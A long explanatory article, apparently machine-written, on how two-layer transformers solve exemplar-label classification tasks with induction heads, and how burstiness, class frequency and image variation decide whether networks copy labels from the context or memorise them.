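# In-context classification tasks that transformers solve by matching and copying

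## The task, the circuit that solves it, and two meanings of in-context learning

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence and predicts what comes next. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. Such a model can often do a new task after seeing a few worked examples in its input. For example, given three English words with their French translations, it will translate a fourth without being retrained. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. It is hard to trace how it works inside a large model, which has billions of weights and is trained on text that mixes tasks of every kind. Many studies therefore train a small transformer on an artificial task. The input contains several labeled items followed by one unlabeled item, and the network has to supply the missing label.

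In most versions of the task, the input already contains the correct label, next to an item that resembles the unlabelled one. A network can succeed by finding that item and copying its label, and two layers of attention are enough to do this. The mechanism is small enough for researchers to take apart, and it has become a standard case for studying how in-context learning arises during training. Researchers disagree about how much of what large language models do it explains.

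### The exemplar-label sequence

The format comes from older work on few-shot learning, where researchers trained networks on a stream of small classification problems, each with new items or a new assignment of labels. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) adapted it in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* to study where in-context learning in language models comes from. Each of their sequences had 17 elements: eight images, each followed by its label, and a final image with no label. The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each labeled item in the context is an exemplar, and the final item is the query.

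Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, shortened the sequence to two exemplar-label pairs and a query. If letters stand for characters and digits for labels, a typical input is "A 0 B 1 A", and the right answer is 0. Their standard data set had five labels and 50 characters, with one drawing of each character. Holding back a fifth of the label pairs for testing left 78,400 different training sequences. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, used random vectors instead of images as exemplars, usually eight per sequence, with 32 possible labels.

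A network can produce the right label in two ways. If a character has the same label in every training sequence, training can store the pairing in the weights, and the network can then produce the label without using the context. Chan and colleagues call this in-weights learning. In-context learning means using information in the current input, with no change to the weights. The word "learning" is slightly confusing here, because training still builds the mechanism, which then handles each new sequence in a single pass.

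Chan and colleagues kept the pairings fixed during training, so the network could either memorize them or read them from the context, and then tested for each ability separately. To test in-context learning, they used two classes of characters that had never occurred in training, with four exemplars each, and randomly assigned them the labels 0 and 1, so the network could get the answer only from the context. They compared the network's outputs for those two labels alone, so guessing would be right half the time. To test in-weights learning, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's class out of the context, where guessing would be right about once in 1,600 tries. Reddy added a test in which a familiar class appears in the context with a label other than its usual one. A network that answers with the swapped label must be taking it from the context. Singh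 and colleagues drew new labels for every training sequence, so the network could not solve the task by memorizing the pairings.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A transformer works on tokens, which in ordinary text are words or pieces of words. In the toy task each exemplar and each label is one token, so "A 0 B 1 A" has five tokens. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a series of layers modifies these vectors. The network makes its prediction from the vector at the last position.

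Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Because it has many dimensions, a single position can hold several pieces of information in different subspaces, and a later layer can read one of them and ignore the rest.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the residual stream at each position. (The query vector is different from the query at the end of the sequence.) The head takes the dot product of one position's query vector with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones, which gives a score for each. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing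 by the total. These weights, called attention weights, determine how much information the head takes from each position. The value vectors carry that information. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, sums the results and adds the total to the residual stream at the position whose query vector was used.

Full-size language models also contain feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Singh and colleagues left these out and trained networks with only two attention layers. Reddy used two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier that turns the final vector into a label.

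### "A 0 B 1 A", step by step

In the first layer, a head called a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. It can do this using position alone. It copies the earlier token's content into the later token's residual stream, in a subspace that the later token's own content does not occupy. Reddy calls this subspace a buffer. After the first layer, the residual stream at position 2 contains both the content of the label 0 and a record that A came before it.

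| Position | Token | Stored in the buffer | Same as the final A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | no |
| 2 | 0 | A | yes |
| 3 | B | 0 | no |
| 4 | 1 | B | no |
| 5 | A | 1 | no |

In the second layer, another head computes the query vector at position 5 from that position's own content, A, and computes the key vectors at all positions from their buffers. Only the buffer at position 2 holds A, so position 2 gets a high score and nearly all the attention. The value vector there comes from the token's own content, 0. The head copies this to position 5, and the network outputs 0. The second-layer head is an induction head, and it forms an induction circuit together with the first-layer head.

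Singh and colleagues count five operations: attending to the previous token, copying its content forward, reading the query, key and value vectors from the right parts of the residual stream, matching, and copying the label to the output. The table shows labels in the buffers at positions 3 and 5, but the task does not require them there, and this part of the copying did not reliably develop in their networks.

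The procedure doesn't depend on what A is, so the same circuit handles a character that never occurred in training, provided the network gives it a usable vector. Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer language model on random tokens repeated three times, text unlike anything in its training data, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. The circuit forms quite suddenly during training, after a long stretch in which the loss barely changes.

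A different arrangement can produce the same behaviour. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found signs of a mechanism that uses positions in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. An earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and fetches their position, and the later head then attends one place further on. Partly because large models are hard to take apart, they define an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the current one last time and makes that token more probable as the output.

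Reddy gives a simple formula for the strength of the match. With N exemplar-label pairs in the context, the attention from the query to the correct label is

e^y / (e^y + 2N)

where y is the score of the correct label. This is the softmax rule with every other score set to zero. There are 2N + 1 tokens in the sequence, and the 2N wrong ones contribute e^0 = 1 each to the total. For N = 2 and y = 0, the correct label gets 1/5 = 0.20 of the attention. So does the wrong label, and the head has no basis for preferring either. At y = 5 the correct label gets about 0.97 and the wrong one less than 0.01. A longer context needs a stronger match: with N = 8, a score of 5 puts about 0.90 on the correct label.

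Reddy sets the score y equal to the strength of the second-layer match times the share of the label's first-layer attention that falls on the preceding exemplar. Suppose the match strength is 5 and N is 2, but the first layer spreads its attention evenly. Reddy's approximation then puts that share at one third, so y is about 1.7 and attention on the correct label is only 0.57. The formula is a simplification, since the other scores in a real network are not exactly zero, but it shows that a strong second-layer match helps much less when the first layer doesn't focus on the preceding exemplar.

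### Why one attention layer is not enough

In a network with a single attention layer, the key vector at each position depends only on the token there and its position. The 0 at position 2 therefore has the same key in "A 0 B 1 A", where the answer is 0, and "B 0 A 1 A", where the answer is 1. The ratio of attention on 0 to attention on 1 is also the same in both sequences, so the head cannot give more attention to the correct label in both.

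Elhage and colleagues describe one-layer, attention-only language models as holding large tables of fixed associations between an earlier token, the current token and the next one. An attention head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" will also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in", because it cannot treat the three tokens jointly. Such a table can encode which tokens tend to go together in the training data, but it has no entry for a pairing that first appears in the current context.

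Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this limitation in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, using an exemplar-label sequence. The sequence has k exemplars, each followed by a label of 0 or 1. One exemplar is a question mark, the others are all 0, and the sequence ends with a second question mark as the query. The correct output is the label after the first question mark. Suppose Alice knows the labels and Bob knows the location of the first question mark. In a single attention layer, the label tokens contribute to the final position through terms that do not depend on any exemplar, so Alice can add up those terms without knowing the location and send Bob the totals. For each head, her message needs a number of bits proportional to m × p, where m is the length of the network's vectors and p is the precision of its numbers. Bob can then finish the computation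 and get the label. Because Alice's message is the same wherever the question mark is, it must let Bob recover any one of the k labels, which requires at least k bits. The product of the number of heads, vector length and precision must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence.

Two layers need only a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector length, and precision that grows as the logarithm of the sequence length. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), which explains how to construct transformers by hand for particular tasks, repeats the one-layer limit and builds its induction heads with more than one layer. The theorem describes how the required size grows with sequence length, so it does not rule out that a sufficiently large single layer could handle sequences of five tokens.

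The difficulty disappears if exemplar and label share a token. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, stacked each exemplar and its label into one vector and proved that, from a suitable starting point, gradient descent trains a single attention layer to find the closest exemplar and return its label. Olsson and colleagues got a similar effect in language models by letting each head blend a token's key vector with the previous token's, in a learned proportion. One-layer models, which had shown little in-context learning by their measure, improved sharply with this change. In the standard format, then, the first layer brings the exemplar's content to the label's position.

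### When classification reduces to copying

The induction circuit solves a few-shot classification task when three conditions hold: the context contains an exemplar of the query's class, that exemplar's label is the answer, and the label is at a fixed distance from the exemplar, normally one token later. The fixed distance lets a head that attends by position connect the exemplar to its label. The toy tasks are built to meet all three conditions, except in the sequences without a matching exemplar that Chan et al. and Reddy include.

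Many few-shot tasks fail at least one of them. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) separates extractive tasks, where the answer appears in the input, from abstractive ones, where the model has to produce it. If the prompt pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing and then gives Egypt, the answer is Cairo, which the model can't copy because it isn't in the prompt. The simple circuit may fail even on an extractive task. One of the paper's examples pairs "foil car purple" with "foil" and then presents "pen cloud window". The answer, "pen", is in the input, but it is not the label of any earlier exemplar, so the model has to infer from the example that the rule is to take the first word.

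A matching exemplar can also carry the wrong label. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on strings of bits labeled by a hidden logical rule. One type of rule made the label 1 only if certain bits had certain values. On rules of this type, copying the label of the most similar earlier string was right 81 percent of the time. The transformers were right 100 percent of the time, so they must have been doing something better than copying from the nearest exemplar.

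The first condition requires an exemplar of the same class as the query, but not necessarily an identical one. In Singh and colleagues' standard set-up the two are identical because each character has only one drawing. Chan and colleagues used all 20 drawings of each character, so the query may differ from every exemplar in the context. Reddy controls how much exemplars of a class differ with a single number, ε. Each exemplar is the vector for its class plus ε times a random vector, rescaled to keep its length about the same. Two members of the same class then have an average dot product of about 1/(1 + ε²), while members of different classes average about zero. At Reddy's usual ε of 0.1, the same-class average is almost 1. At ε = 1 it falls to one half, which would cut a score of 5 to 2.5 and, with two pairs in the context, reduce attention on the correct label from 0.97 to about 0.75.

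A circuit that matches by similarity behaves like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new item the label of the closest known item. If the scores are large, almost all the attention goes to the closest exemplar. With smaller scores, the head returns a mixture of labels weighted toward the closer exemplars.

Some evidence suggests that language models trained on ordinary text contain heads of this kind. Bhattamishra and colleagues froze the weights of GPT-2, trained only new input and output layers around it, and gave it sequences of 100 bit strings. The first 20 had random labels, and each of the other 80 had the label of the most similar earlier string. The frozen model was almost always right on those 80, and some of its heads attended from a string to the label of its nearest neighbour. A transformer of the same size with random frozen weights hardly beat guessing, which suggests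 that the heads came from GPT-2's training on text. Olsson and colleagues describe a similar head in a language model with 13 billion parameters. They gave the model lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. The head put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category. On random tokens, it also met their strict definition of an induction head. They chose this head to illustrate what an induction head can do, so the example doesn't show how common such heads are.

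### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers use "in-context learning" for two quantities. The first is few-shot accuracy, the share of queries a model answers correctly after a few worked examples. For instance, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) gives a model ten input-output pairs and one query, and averages the results over 19 language tasks. The toy studies measure few-shot accuracy on a single artificial task.

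The other involves no particular task. A language model usually predicts words late in a document better than words near its beginning, because it has more to go on. The loss at position t, written L(t), is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came there. The token-loss difference is

L(50) − L(500)

averaged over many texts. A positive value means that the additional context helped. Olsson and colleagues introduced this measure, with the opposite sign, as an "in-context learning score", and chose the two positions more or less arbitrarily. The name token-loss difference comes from Yin and Steinhardt, who wanted to stop people confusing it with few-shot accuracy.

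Olsson and colleagues tied the token-loss difference to induction heads. They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) to about 0.4 within a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads appeared in the same window. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token is about one and a half times as high at position 500 as at position 50. They also examined the opening of a Harry Potter novel token by token and found that predictions improved mostly on repeated phrases. Predictions got worse where copying gives the wrong token. For example, at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the model predicted "Dursley" again.

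They acknowledged that coincidence in time is weak evidence, because some third change, such as a general ability to combine heads across layers, could have produced both the induction heads and the improvement. They therefore also tested the link by intervening on models. Blending the keys, as described above, moved the improvement earlier in models with two or more layers. Removing induction heads from small trained models eliminated much of the token-loss difference, and almost all of it in models without feed-forward layers. They did not remove heads from their largest models, so the evidence there consisted of correlation, selected examples such as the month-and-animal head, and the resemblance between large and small models. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, and as medium and correlational for large models.

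In the toy task, the distinction between the two quantities hardly matters, because the only token the network has to predict is a label that it can copy. Ordinary text is full of repeated names and phrases, and copying them lowers the loss late in a document even if the model fails at few-shot tasks, such as naming the capital of Egypt after two examples of countries and their capitals. A large token-loss difference therefore does not guarantee high few-shot accuracy, and experiments on trained language models find that disabling heads can affect the two differently.

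## How training data decides between copying and memorising

Reshuffling the labels for every training sequence forces a network to use the context. Ordinary text doesn't, because most words keep their meanings from one document to the next and training can store those meanings in the weights. Yet models trained on text also learn in context. To find out which properties of the data cause this, Chan and colleagues kept each character's label fixed, so that copying and memorizing gave the same answer, and altered the data one property at a time.

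The training data has three properties borrowed from language. A name that is rare overall may occur many times in one article. A few words are extremely common and most are rare. Many words have several meanings, and the surrounding text usually settles which one applies.

### Clusters, rare classes and varied drawings

The network had 12 layers and worked with vectors of 64 numbers. A separate image network, trained alongside it, turned each drawing into a vector. Training mixed bursty and non-bursty sequences. In a bursty sequence, three of the eight exemplars came from the query's class and three from one other class, so the network could not succeed by giving the most frequent label. In a non-bursty sequence, the classes were chosen at random from the full set, so the query's class was almost always missing from the context and the network had to rely on its weights alone.

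In-context learning needed both bursty sequences and a large number of classes. A higher share of bursty sequences raised accuracy on the in-context test and lowered it on the in-weights test, as expected, since only memorization helps on non-bursty sequences. Chan and colleagues also varied the number of classes while holding the share of bursty sequences at 90 percent. Going from 100 classes to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Both trends continued when they rotated and mirrored the characters to get 12,800 classes. Some characters look the same after a rotation, so a few images had more than one label, which may have added to the effect. With more classes, each one appears less often in training, but this explains only part of the result. After the same number of exposures to each class, the network with 1,600 classes was still far behind in memorizing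 them.

Two other changes loosened the link between a character and its label. The first gave each class several possible labels. The researchers picked one at random for each sequence and used it throughout that sequence, much as a word with two meanings usually keeps one of them throughout a text. The more labels a class had, the stronger in-context learning became. The second change varied the drawings. At one extreme, every exemplar of a class was the same image; at the other, it could be any of the 20 drawings. In between, the researchers added random noise to a single image. More variation strengthened in-context learning, which surprised them because it also makes the classification problem harder. It hampered memorization more than it hampered copying. Reddy later found the effects of class count and within-class variation in a two-layer network too.

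Chan and colleagues repeated these experiments with two kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. These networks matched the transformer in depth, layer size and number of parameters, and trained on the same data (1,600 classes, 90 percent bursty). They never did better than chance on the in-context test, whatever the training settings. They were also no better than the transformer at memorising, so a stronger tendency to memorise doesn't explain the failure. An attention head can access an earlier exemplar directly, while a recurrent network can use only the details kept in its summary. Other researchers have since trained recurrent and even simple feed-forward networks to learn in context under particular conditions, so the ability isn't unique to transformers.

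### Skewed frequencies, in networks and in people

In all of these experiments every class was equally frequent, and no network kept both abilities. Large language models plainly have both. Chan and colleagues suspected that the uneven frequencies of words were responsible, and drew their classes from a Zipfian distribution, in which the probability of the class with rank x is proportional to

1 / x^α

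The exponent α sets how skewed the class frequencies are. At α = 0, all classes are equally frequent. At α = 1, with 12,800 classes, the most common class makes up about 10 percent of draws and the ten most common make up about 29 percent. At α = 3, the three most common classes make up 97 percent.

With no skew in class frequencies, the network learned only in context, while with a strong skew it memorized the common classes and lost in-context learning. At an exponent of 1, roughly the value for natural languages, it did well on both the in-context test and the in-weights test for the ten most common classes. It did not memorize the remaining classes at any exponent. The common classes evidently appeared often enough to memorize, while the many rare ones still encouraged copying. Chan and colleagues warned that the best exponent may differ with the training regime. When the in-context test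 counted all labels, not just 0 and 1, the networks trained at an exponent of 1 scored lower, though still above chance, because they were less likely to answer with a label from the context.

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) tried the same manipulation on people. They recruited 530 participants over several experiments. Seven pictures and seven numbers formed a ring around a query picture. During training, the query picture also appeared in the ring, and the correct number was always three places clockwise from it. Participants weren't told this rule, but they got feedback after every trial, so they could either work it out or memorize the number that went with each picture. In the first experiment, four groups of 30 did 150 training trials each. At an exponent of 0, every trial had a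 new query picture, while at an exponent of 4, a single picture was the query in 139 of the trials.

All the groups learned the task about equally well, but the skew in their training data affected whether they learned the rule or memorised the numbers. People trained without skew were right 86 percent of the time on new pictures, where only the rule could help, and 7 percent of the time when they had to recall a number, no better than guessing among ten. People trained at a skew exponent of 4 scored 17 percent on new pictures and 97 percent on recall. Small two-layer transformers showed the same trade-off, and both people and transformers switched from the rule to recall at an exponent of about 1.

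However, almost no individual learner did well on both tests at that exponent, including only five of the 127 participants. Among the transformers, 27 percent only learned in context, 67 percent only memorized, and the other 7 percent had memorized some classes and were slightly above chance on the in-context test. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield conclude that Chan and colleagues' "sweet spot" is true of averages but not of single networks. Their evidence is good for their own setting, where larger and deeper networks gave the same result, but weaker for Chan and colleagues' networks, which trained for 500,000 steps rather than 5,000. The few small transformers with middling scores on both tests had not mastered their training data.

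A mixture that drew half the query pictures from a uniform distribution and half from one with an exponent of 2 worked better, and 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people learned both strategies. When the diverse and repetitive pictures came in separate halves of training, people who saw the diverse ones first did better on new pictures than people who saw the repetitive ones first, and recalled familiar pictures just as well. The transformers learned whichever strategy suited the first half of training and lost it during the second.

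In another experiment, participants moved a small window over a blurred display, and the window's position showed where they were looking. Those trained on diverse pictures usually found the copy of the query in the ring and then moved to the number three places further along. A transformer trained the same way took similar steps with its two attention heads, but the first head linked every picture in the context to its number in parallel, while people linked only the picture they needed.

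### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues had noticed that some networks moved from in-context to in-weights learning during training, mostly when the data was less bursty. This makes sense, because copying can't solve a sequence that contains no matching exemplar. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) made every sequence bursty, so that copying was always enough, and trained for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times longer. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then declined toward chance. Meanwhile, accuracy on the training task was 100 percent and the training loss kept falling, so the loss alone didn't reveal the decline.

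Repeated sequences did not cause the fading, since the data allowed more than 10^27 different sequences and the network saw a minute fraction of them. The fading also occurred in deeper networks, and in networks whose exemplars came from the word vectors of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, instead of drawings. More classes slowed the decline, while more drawings per class raised the peak but made the decline steeper. Singh and colleagues compared two data sets of 256,000 exemplar-label pairs each, and training on 12,800 classes of 20 images gave a higher peak and a gentler decline than training on 1,600 classes of 160. A Zipf exponent of 1 greatly delayed the peak, and at an exponent of 2 in-context learning never appeared.

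The most effective remedy was L2 regularization, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss. A moderate penalty stopped the decline until the end of training, and in-weights learning faded instead. This suggests that the copying mechanism needs smaller weights than the memorizing one.

They also looked for signs that the two mechanisms compete for room in the residual stream. In networks with longer vectors, copying peaked higher and declined more slowly. To test whether longer vectors simply make copying easier, they trained other networks on data that could be solved only by copying or only by memorization. Longer vectors consistently helped memorization but not copying, which fits competition better. Penalizing only the feed-forward layers or the image network also slowed the fading, whereas penalizing only the attention layers did not. This fits too, since earlier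 studies had located memorized facts in feed-forward layers. But a two-layer network without feed-forward layers later showed the same rise and fall, so the pattern doesn't depend on them.

### A later strategy that still needs the context

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) used that smaller network to find out what replaces copying. The network had eight attention heads in each layer and was trained on 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each. Every sequence had two exemplar-label pairs and a query from one of the same two classes, usually a different drawing from the exemplar. Suppose training always pairs class X with label 24, Y with 25 and Z with 26. The table shows the answer each strategy gives when the query is X.

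| Test sequence | Copying the matching exemplar's label | Memory alone | The strategy that took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| X 0 Y 1 X | 0 | 24 | a guess between 0 and 1 |
| Y 25 Z 26 X | a guess between 25 and 26 | 24 | a guess between 25 and 26 |
| Y 24 Z 26 X | a guess between 24 and 26 | 24 | 24 |
| X 25 Y 24 X | 25 | 24 | 24 |

Early in training, the network's answers matched the copying column. Both strategies were then present for a long stretch, and eventually its answers matched the last column. At the end of training, it was right about 99 percent of the time on sequences like the third, when the researchers compared its outputs for the two labels in the context. On sequences like the second, where the right label was missing from the context, it found that label among 12,800 only 0.08 percent of the time. It had stored the pairings but could use them only to choose between labels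 in the context. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

The two tests that Chan and colleagues designed correspond to the first two rows, and this strategy does badly on both. The 2025 study revealed it by adding a sequence on which it gives a distinctive answer. The 2023 study had found an early sign of it, which was that networks recalled a label more accurately if that label was somewhere in the context. A behavioural test can only separate strategies that give different answers on its sequences. It also reveals little about how the network arrives at an answer. Success on "X 0 Y 1 X" shows that the network used the pairings in the context, but either an induction circuit or the position-based mechanism that Olsson and colleagues found signs of in GPT-2 would produce that result. Scores slightly above chance are even harder to interpret. In the comparison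 with humans, the 7 percent of transformers with middling scores had learned to pick any label from the context at random, which was right about one time in seven instead of one in ten.

Singh and colleagues found that, at the end of training, the second-layer heads attended from the query to the label that training had paired with it, regardless of which exemplar was next to that label, and copied the label to the output. When they set a single head's attention to a label by hand, its output followed that label. A one-layer network trained on the same data learned the strategy equally well. The pairing of query and label is a fixed association, like the ones Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer language models.

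Even so, the two-layer network relied on its first layer. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys cut accuracy from 98.7 to 57.5 percent, and removing its contribution to the values cut it to 59.3 percent, where guessing would give 50. The network depended on the first layer because its second-layer heads were the induction heads from the copying phase, which had hardly changed. The first-layer heads had attended from each label to the exemplar before it, but now attended from each label to itself. The second layer therefore compared the query with information about the label instead of the neighbouring exemplar. Singh and colleagues think that the first layer learned to turn each label into a typical vector for its class, though they could not confirm this directly.

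A test of this account mixed weights from different moments of one training run. Combining the final second layer with earlier versions of the first layer reproduced the rise and fall of copying, but not the initial flat stretch. After the first layer was frozen, the network's behaviour stopped changing, even though the second layer kept training.

### Why copying comes first, and how to make it last

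Since the two strategies share a second layer, learning one can help with the other. Singh and colleagues trained a network on data with reshuffled labels, so that only copying could work, and the network got stuck on a long plateau. Copying appeared more slowly than it did when memorising was also possible. When they gave the network a second layer from one that had finished training on fixed labels, copying appeared quickly.

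That second layer had earlier been part of a copying circuit, which might have explained its usefulness. They repeated the experiment with second layers from a network that had trained only on sequences like the third row of the table and had never learned to copy. Second layers taken after roughly 10 to 32 million training sequences still enabled copying, but earlier and later ones did not. Once the memory-based strategy had fully formed, switching to bursty data no longer produced any copying. So copying emerges on the way to the memory-based strategy, if that strategy forms slowly enough.

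They condensed this into a small model that learns four vectors, a, b, c and d, by gradient descent. The starred versions are the targets:

loss = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, and ‖·‖² is a sum of squares. The vector a represents the first layer's role in copying, and d represents its role in the memory-based strategy. Both strategies need the second-layer parts b and c. Because the first two factors are multiplied, reducing either one lowers the loss. The last term penalizes having a and d at once, so α (here unrelated to the Zipf exponent) is the strength of the competition between the strategies. The constant μ is a small error that copying cannot remove.

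In their simulations, d had 160 entries and the other vectors had 20, which made the memory-based strategy slower to learn. When μ and α were both 0.1, copying formed first and then disappeared as d took shape. When μ was zero, copying still formed first but did not disappear. The simulation also showed a brief setback in the memory-based strategy at about the time copying formed, and the researchers then found the same dip in the real network's loss. Because they had chosen the form of the model to match what they already knew, the rise and fall of copying is weak support for it, and the dip and the prediction about μ are stronger evidence.

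In the real network, the leftover error comes from differences between drawings. To copy, the network must match the query with another drawing of the same character, whereas the memory-based strategy matches it with a label that never varies. By Reddy's formula, a less exact match leaves less attention on the correct label. Even if the network gives the right answer every time, its loss depends on the probability it assigns to that answer, so training keeps favouring the strategy that assigns it a higher probability.

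The model implies that copying should last if the matching exemplar is the same drawing as the query. When Singh and colleagues tested this, they kept 20 drawings per class, so memorizing was as hard as before, and copying persisted in the two-layer network. In a 12-layer network with eight exemplar-label pairs, copying showed no sign of declining by the end of training. That result is less conclusive because copying fades slowly in the larger network and had not completely disappeared in the ordinary run either.

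This result is in some tension with Chan and colleagues' finding that varied drawings promote in-context learning, but the two concern different comparisons. Variation across the whole data set helps copying appear because it makes memorizing harder. When the query's drawing differs from its match in the same sequence, copying is less exact, which helps memorizing predominate later. Repeating the query's exact drawing removes only this second kind of variation.

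### A gate between memory and context

Another explanation needs no shared parts. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, a paper led by Bryan Chan rather than Stephanie Chan, who led the 2022 study, treat the network as two separate predictors and a gate:

prediction = α × g(query) + (1 − α) × h(context, query)

The predictor g is a table with an entry for every possible query and ignores the context. The predictor h is a simplified induction head that averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to exemplars that resemble the query. The gate α lies between 0 and 1 and can differ between inputs. The theory assumes that α favours whichever predictor has the lower expected error on new data.

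The two errors behave differently. After n examples of a given query, the best possible table has an excess loss of about

((C − 1)/2) × log(n)/n

where C is the number of classes. This shrinks toward zero as training continues. The error of h has a floor, because there is a limit to how sharply it can weight similar exemplars, and some weight always falls on irrelevant labels. In one of their examples, with ten classes, eight labels in the context and almost no noise, a single irrelevant label keeps the loss of h above about 0.028. By their formulas, g gets below that after roughly 2,000 examples of the query. Before that point the gate should choose the context, and afterwards memory. Rare classes take longer to reach the crossover, which is why a long tail of them sustains in-context learning.

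A real network has no direct measure of its error on new data, but its loss on each fresh training example, computed before it learns from that example, serves as a small test. Bryan Chan and colleagues proved that a gate trained on these losses by ordinary gradient methods does about as well, on average, as the best choice between copying and memorising made in hindsight.

Small transformers trained on vectors behaved largely as predicted. In-context learning disappeared sooner for common classes than for rare ones, so for a time a network copied labels for rare classes and recalled them for common ones. In-context learning lasted longer with 95 rare classes than with five, and with enough noise in the exemplars it never faded. The researchers also fine-tuned a language model, Google's Gemini Nano 1 with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions and answers about where people live, such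 as that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. When they stated in the prompt that Kaitlyn lives in an invented city and asked again, the original model always gave the invented city, while the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorized one. This shows that memorization can override context in a language model, but eight facts are too few to show how often ordinary training has that effect.

The theory explains well why frequency, noise and class count matter. It explains less about the 2023 experiments, where both strategies reach perfect accuracy, and the paper leaves that case open. In-context learning persisted in some of the paper's own runs of this kind. Because g and h learn separately, the theory also can't explain how memorization could help copying emerge, as it did through the shared second layer in the 2025 experiments. Nor does it include a strategy that recalls a label only when the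 label is in the context.

Work on a different task suggests that fading may not occur when the training data is diverse enough. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The network memorized the chains when there were few of them. Above a first threshold in the number of chains, it initially learned to estimate the transition probabilities from the context, which also works for new chains, and later switched to memorization. The time before that switch grew steeply as the number of chains approached a second threshold, and Gibson and colleagues hypothesize that above it the general solution lasts indefinitely. They attribute the first threshold to a race between subcircuits, an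 explanation also given in Nguyen and Nallamala (2025), *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, and the second to the network's limited capacity to store chains.

### Exact copies in photographs and brain recordings

Omniglot characters are simple line drawings, but Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also tested natural images. In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Across Modalities*, they found that the recipe of 90 percent bursty sequences produced no in-context learning on CIFAR-100 (small photographs of objects), Caltech-101 (larger ones) or DTD (textures). In-context learning appeared on all three when they replaced the context images from the query's class with copies of the query image itself. The networks could then also classify images from new classes, where the exemplars and the query were different images,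 so they had learned to do more than spot identical pictures. Learning in the weights ended up about as good as before. On Omniglot, one exact copy in the context was enough, without repeating the class further.

Their explanation is that exact copies help the induction circuit form, because neither half of it is useful alone. A previous-token head lowers the loss only if a later head can match the query, and matching helps only if the labels already carry information about their exemplars. When the context contains the query image itself, matching is nearly trivial, so the previous-token head can start to form. In three-layer networks with one head per layer, attention from labels to the preceding image rose with exact copies and stayed low without them. The natural image sets also had only 37 to 91 training classes, compared with Omniglot's 1,600. Having few classes discourages in-context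 learning by itself, which may partly explain why burstiness alone failed.

Making memorization harder also helped in-context learning. On Omniglot with only 200 classes, bursty data alone produced no in-context learning, but it emerged when Bratulić and colleagues gave the query's class a wrong label in 20 percent of sequences. In bursty sequences they changed the label in the context as well, so copying still gave the expected answer but memorized labels did not. On 15 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, in-context learning needed exact copies, and label swapping strengthened it. They report that the approach also works for EEG, recordings of electrical activity in the brain, where a network could classify signals from a new data set without retraining.

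They also counted repeated phrases in Wikipedia and two collections of web text, and found many exact repetitions within stretches of 2,048 tokens. They suggest that this is why in-context learning emerges so readily in language models and doesn't seem to fade there, but they did not test this by training a language model on text without such repetitions. In their image experiments, exact copies made in-context learning more stable, but one of the three-layer networks still lost the ability later in training. A tenth of that network's training sequences contained no matching exemplar, so memorizing could always improve its predictions, unlike in the 2025 experiments.

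## What the training curve and attention patterns show

Accuracy on test sequences shows when a network has begun to copy labels, but researchers have to look inside the network during training to see how the copying circuit forms. Reddy did this with a task and a network small enough to follow each part of the circuit separately.

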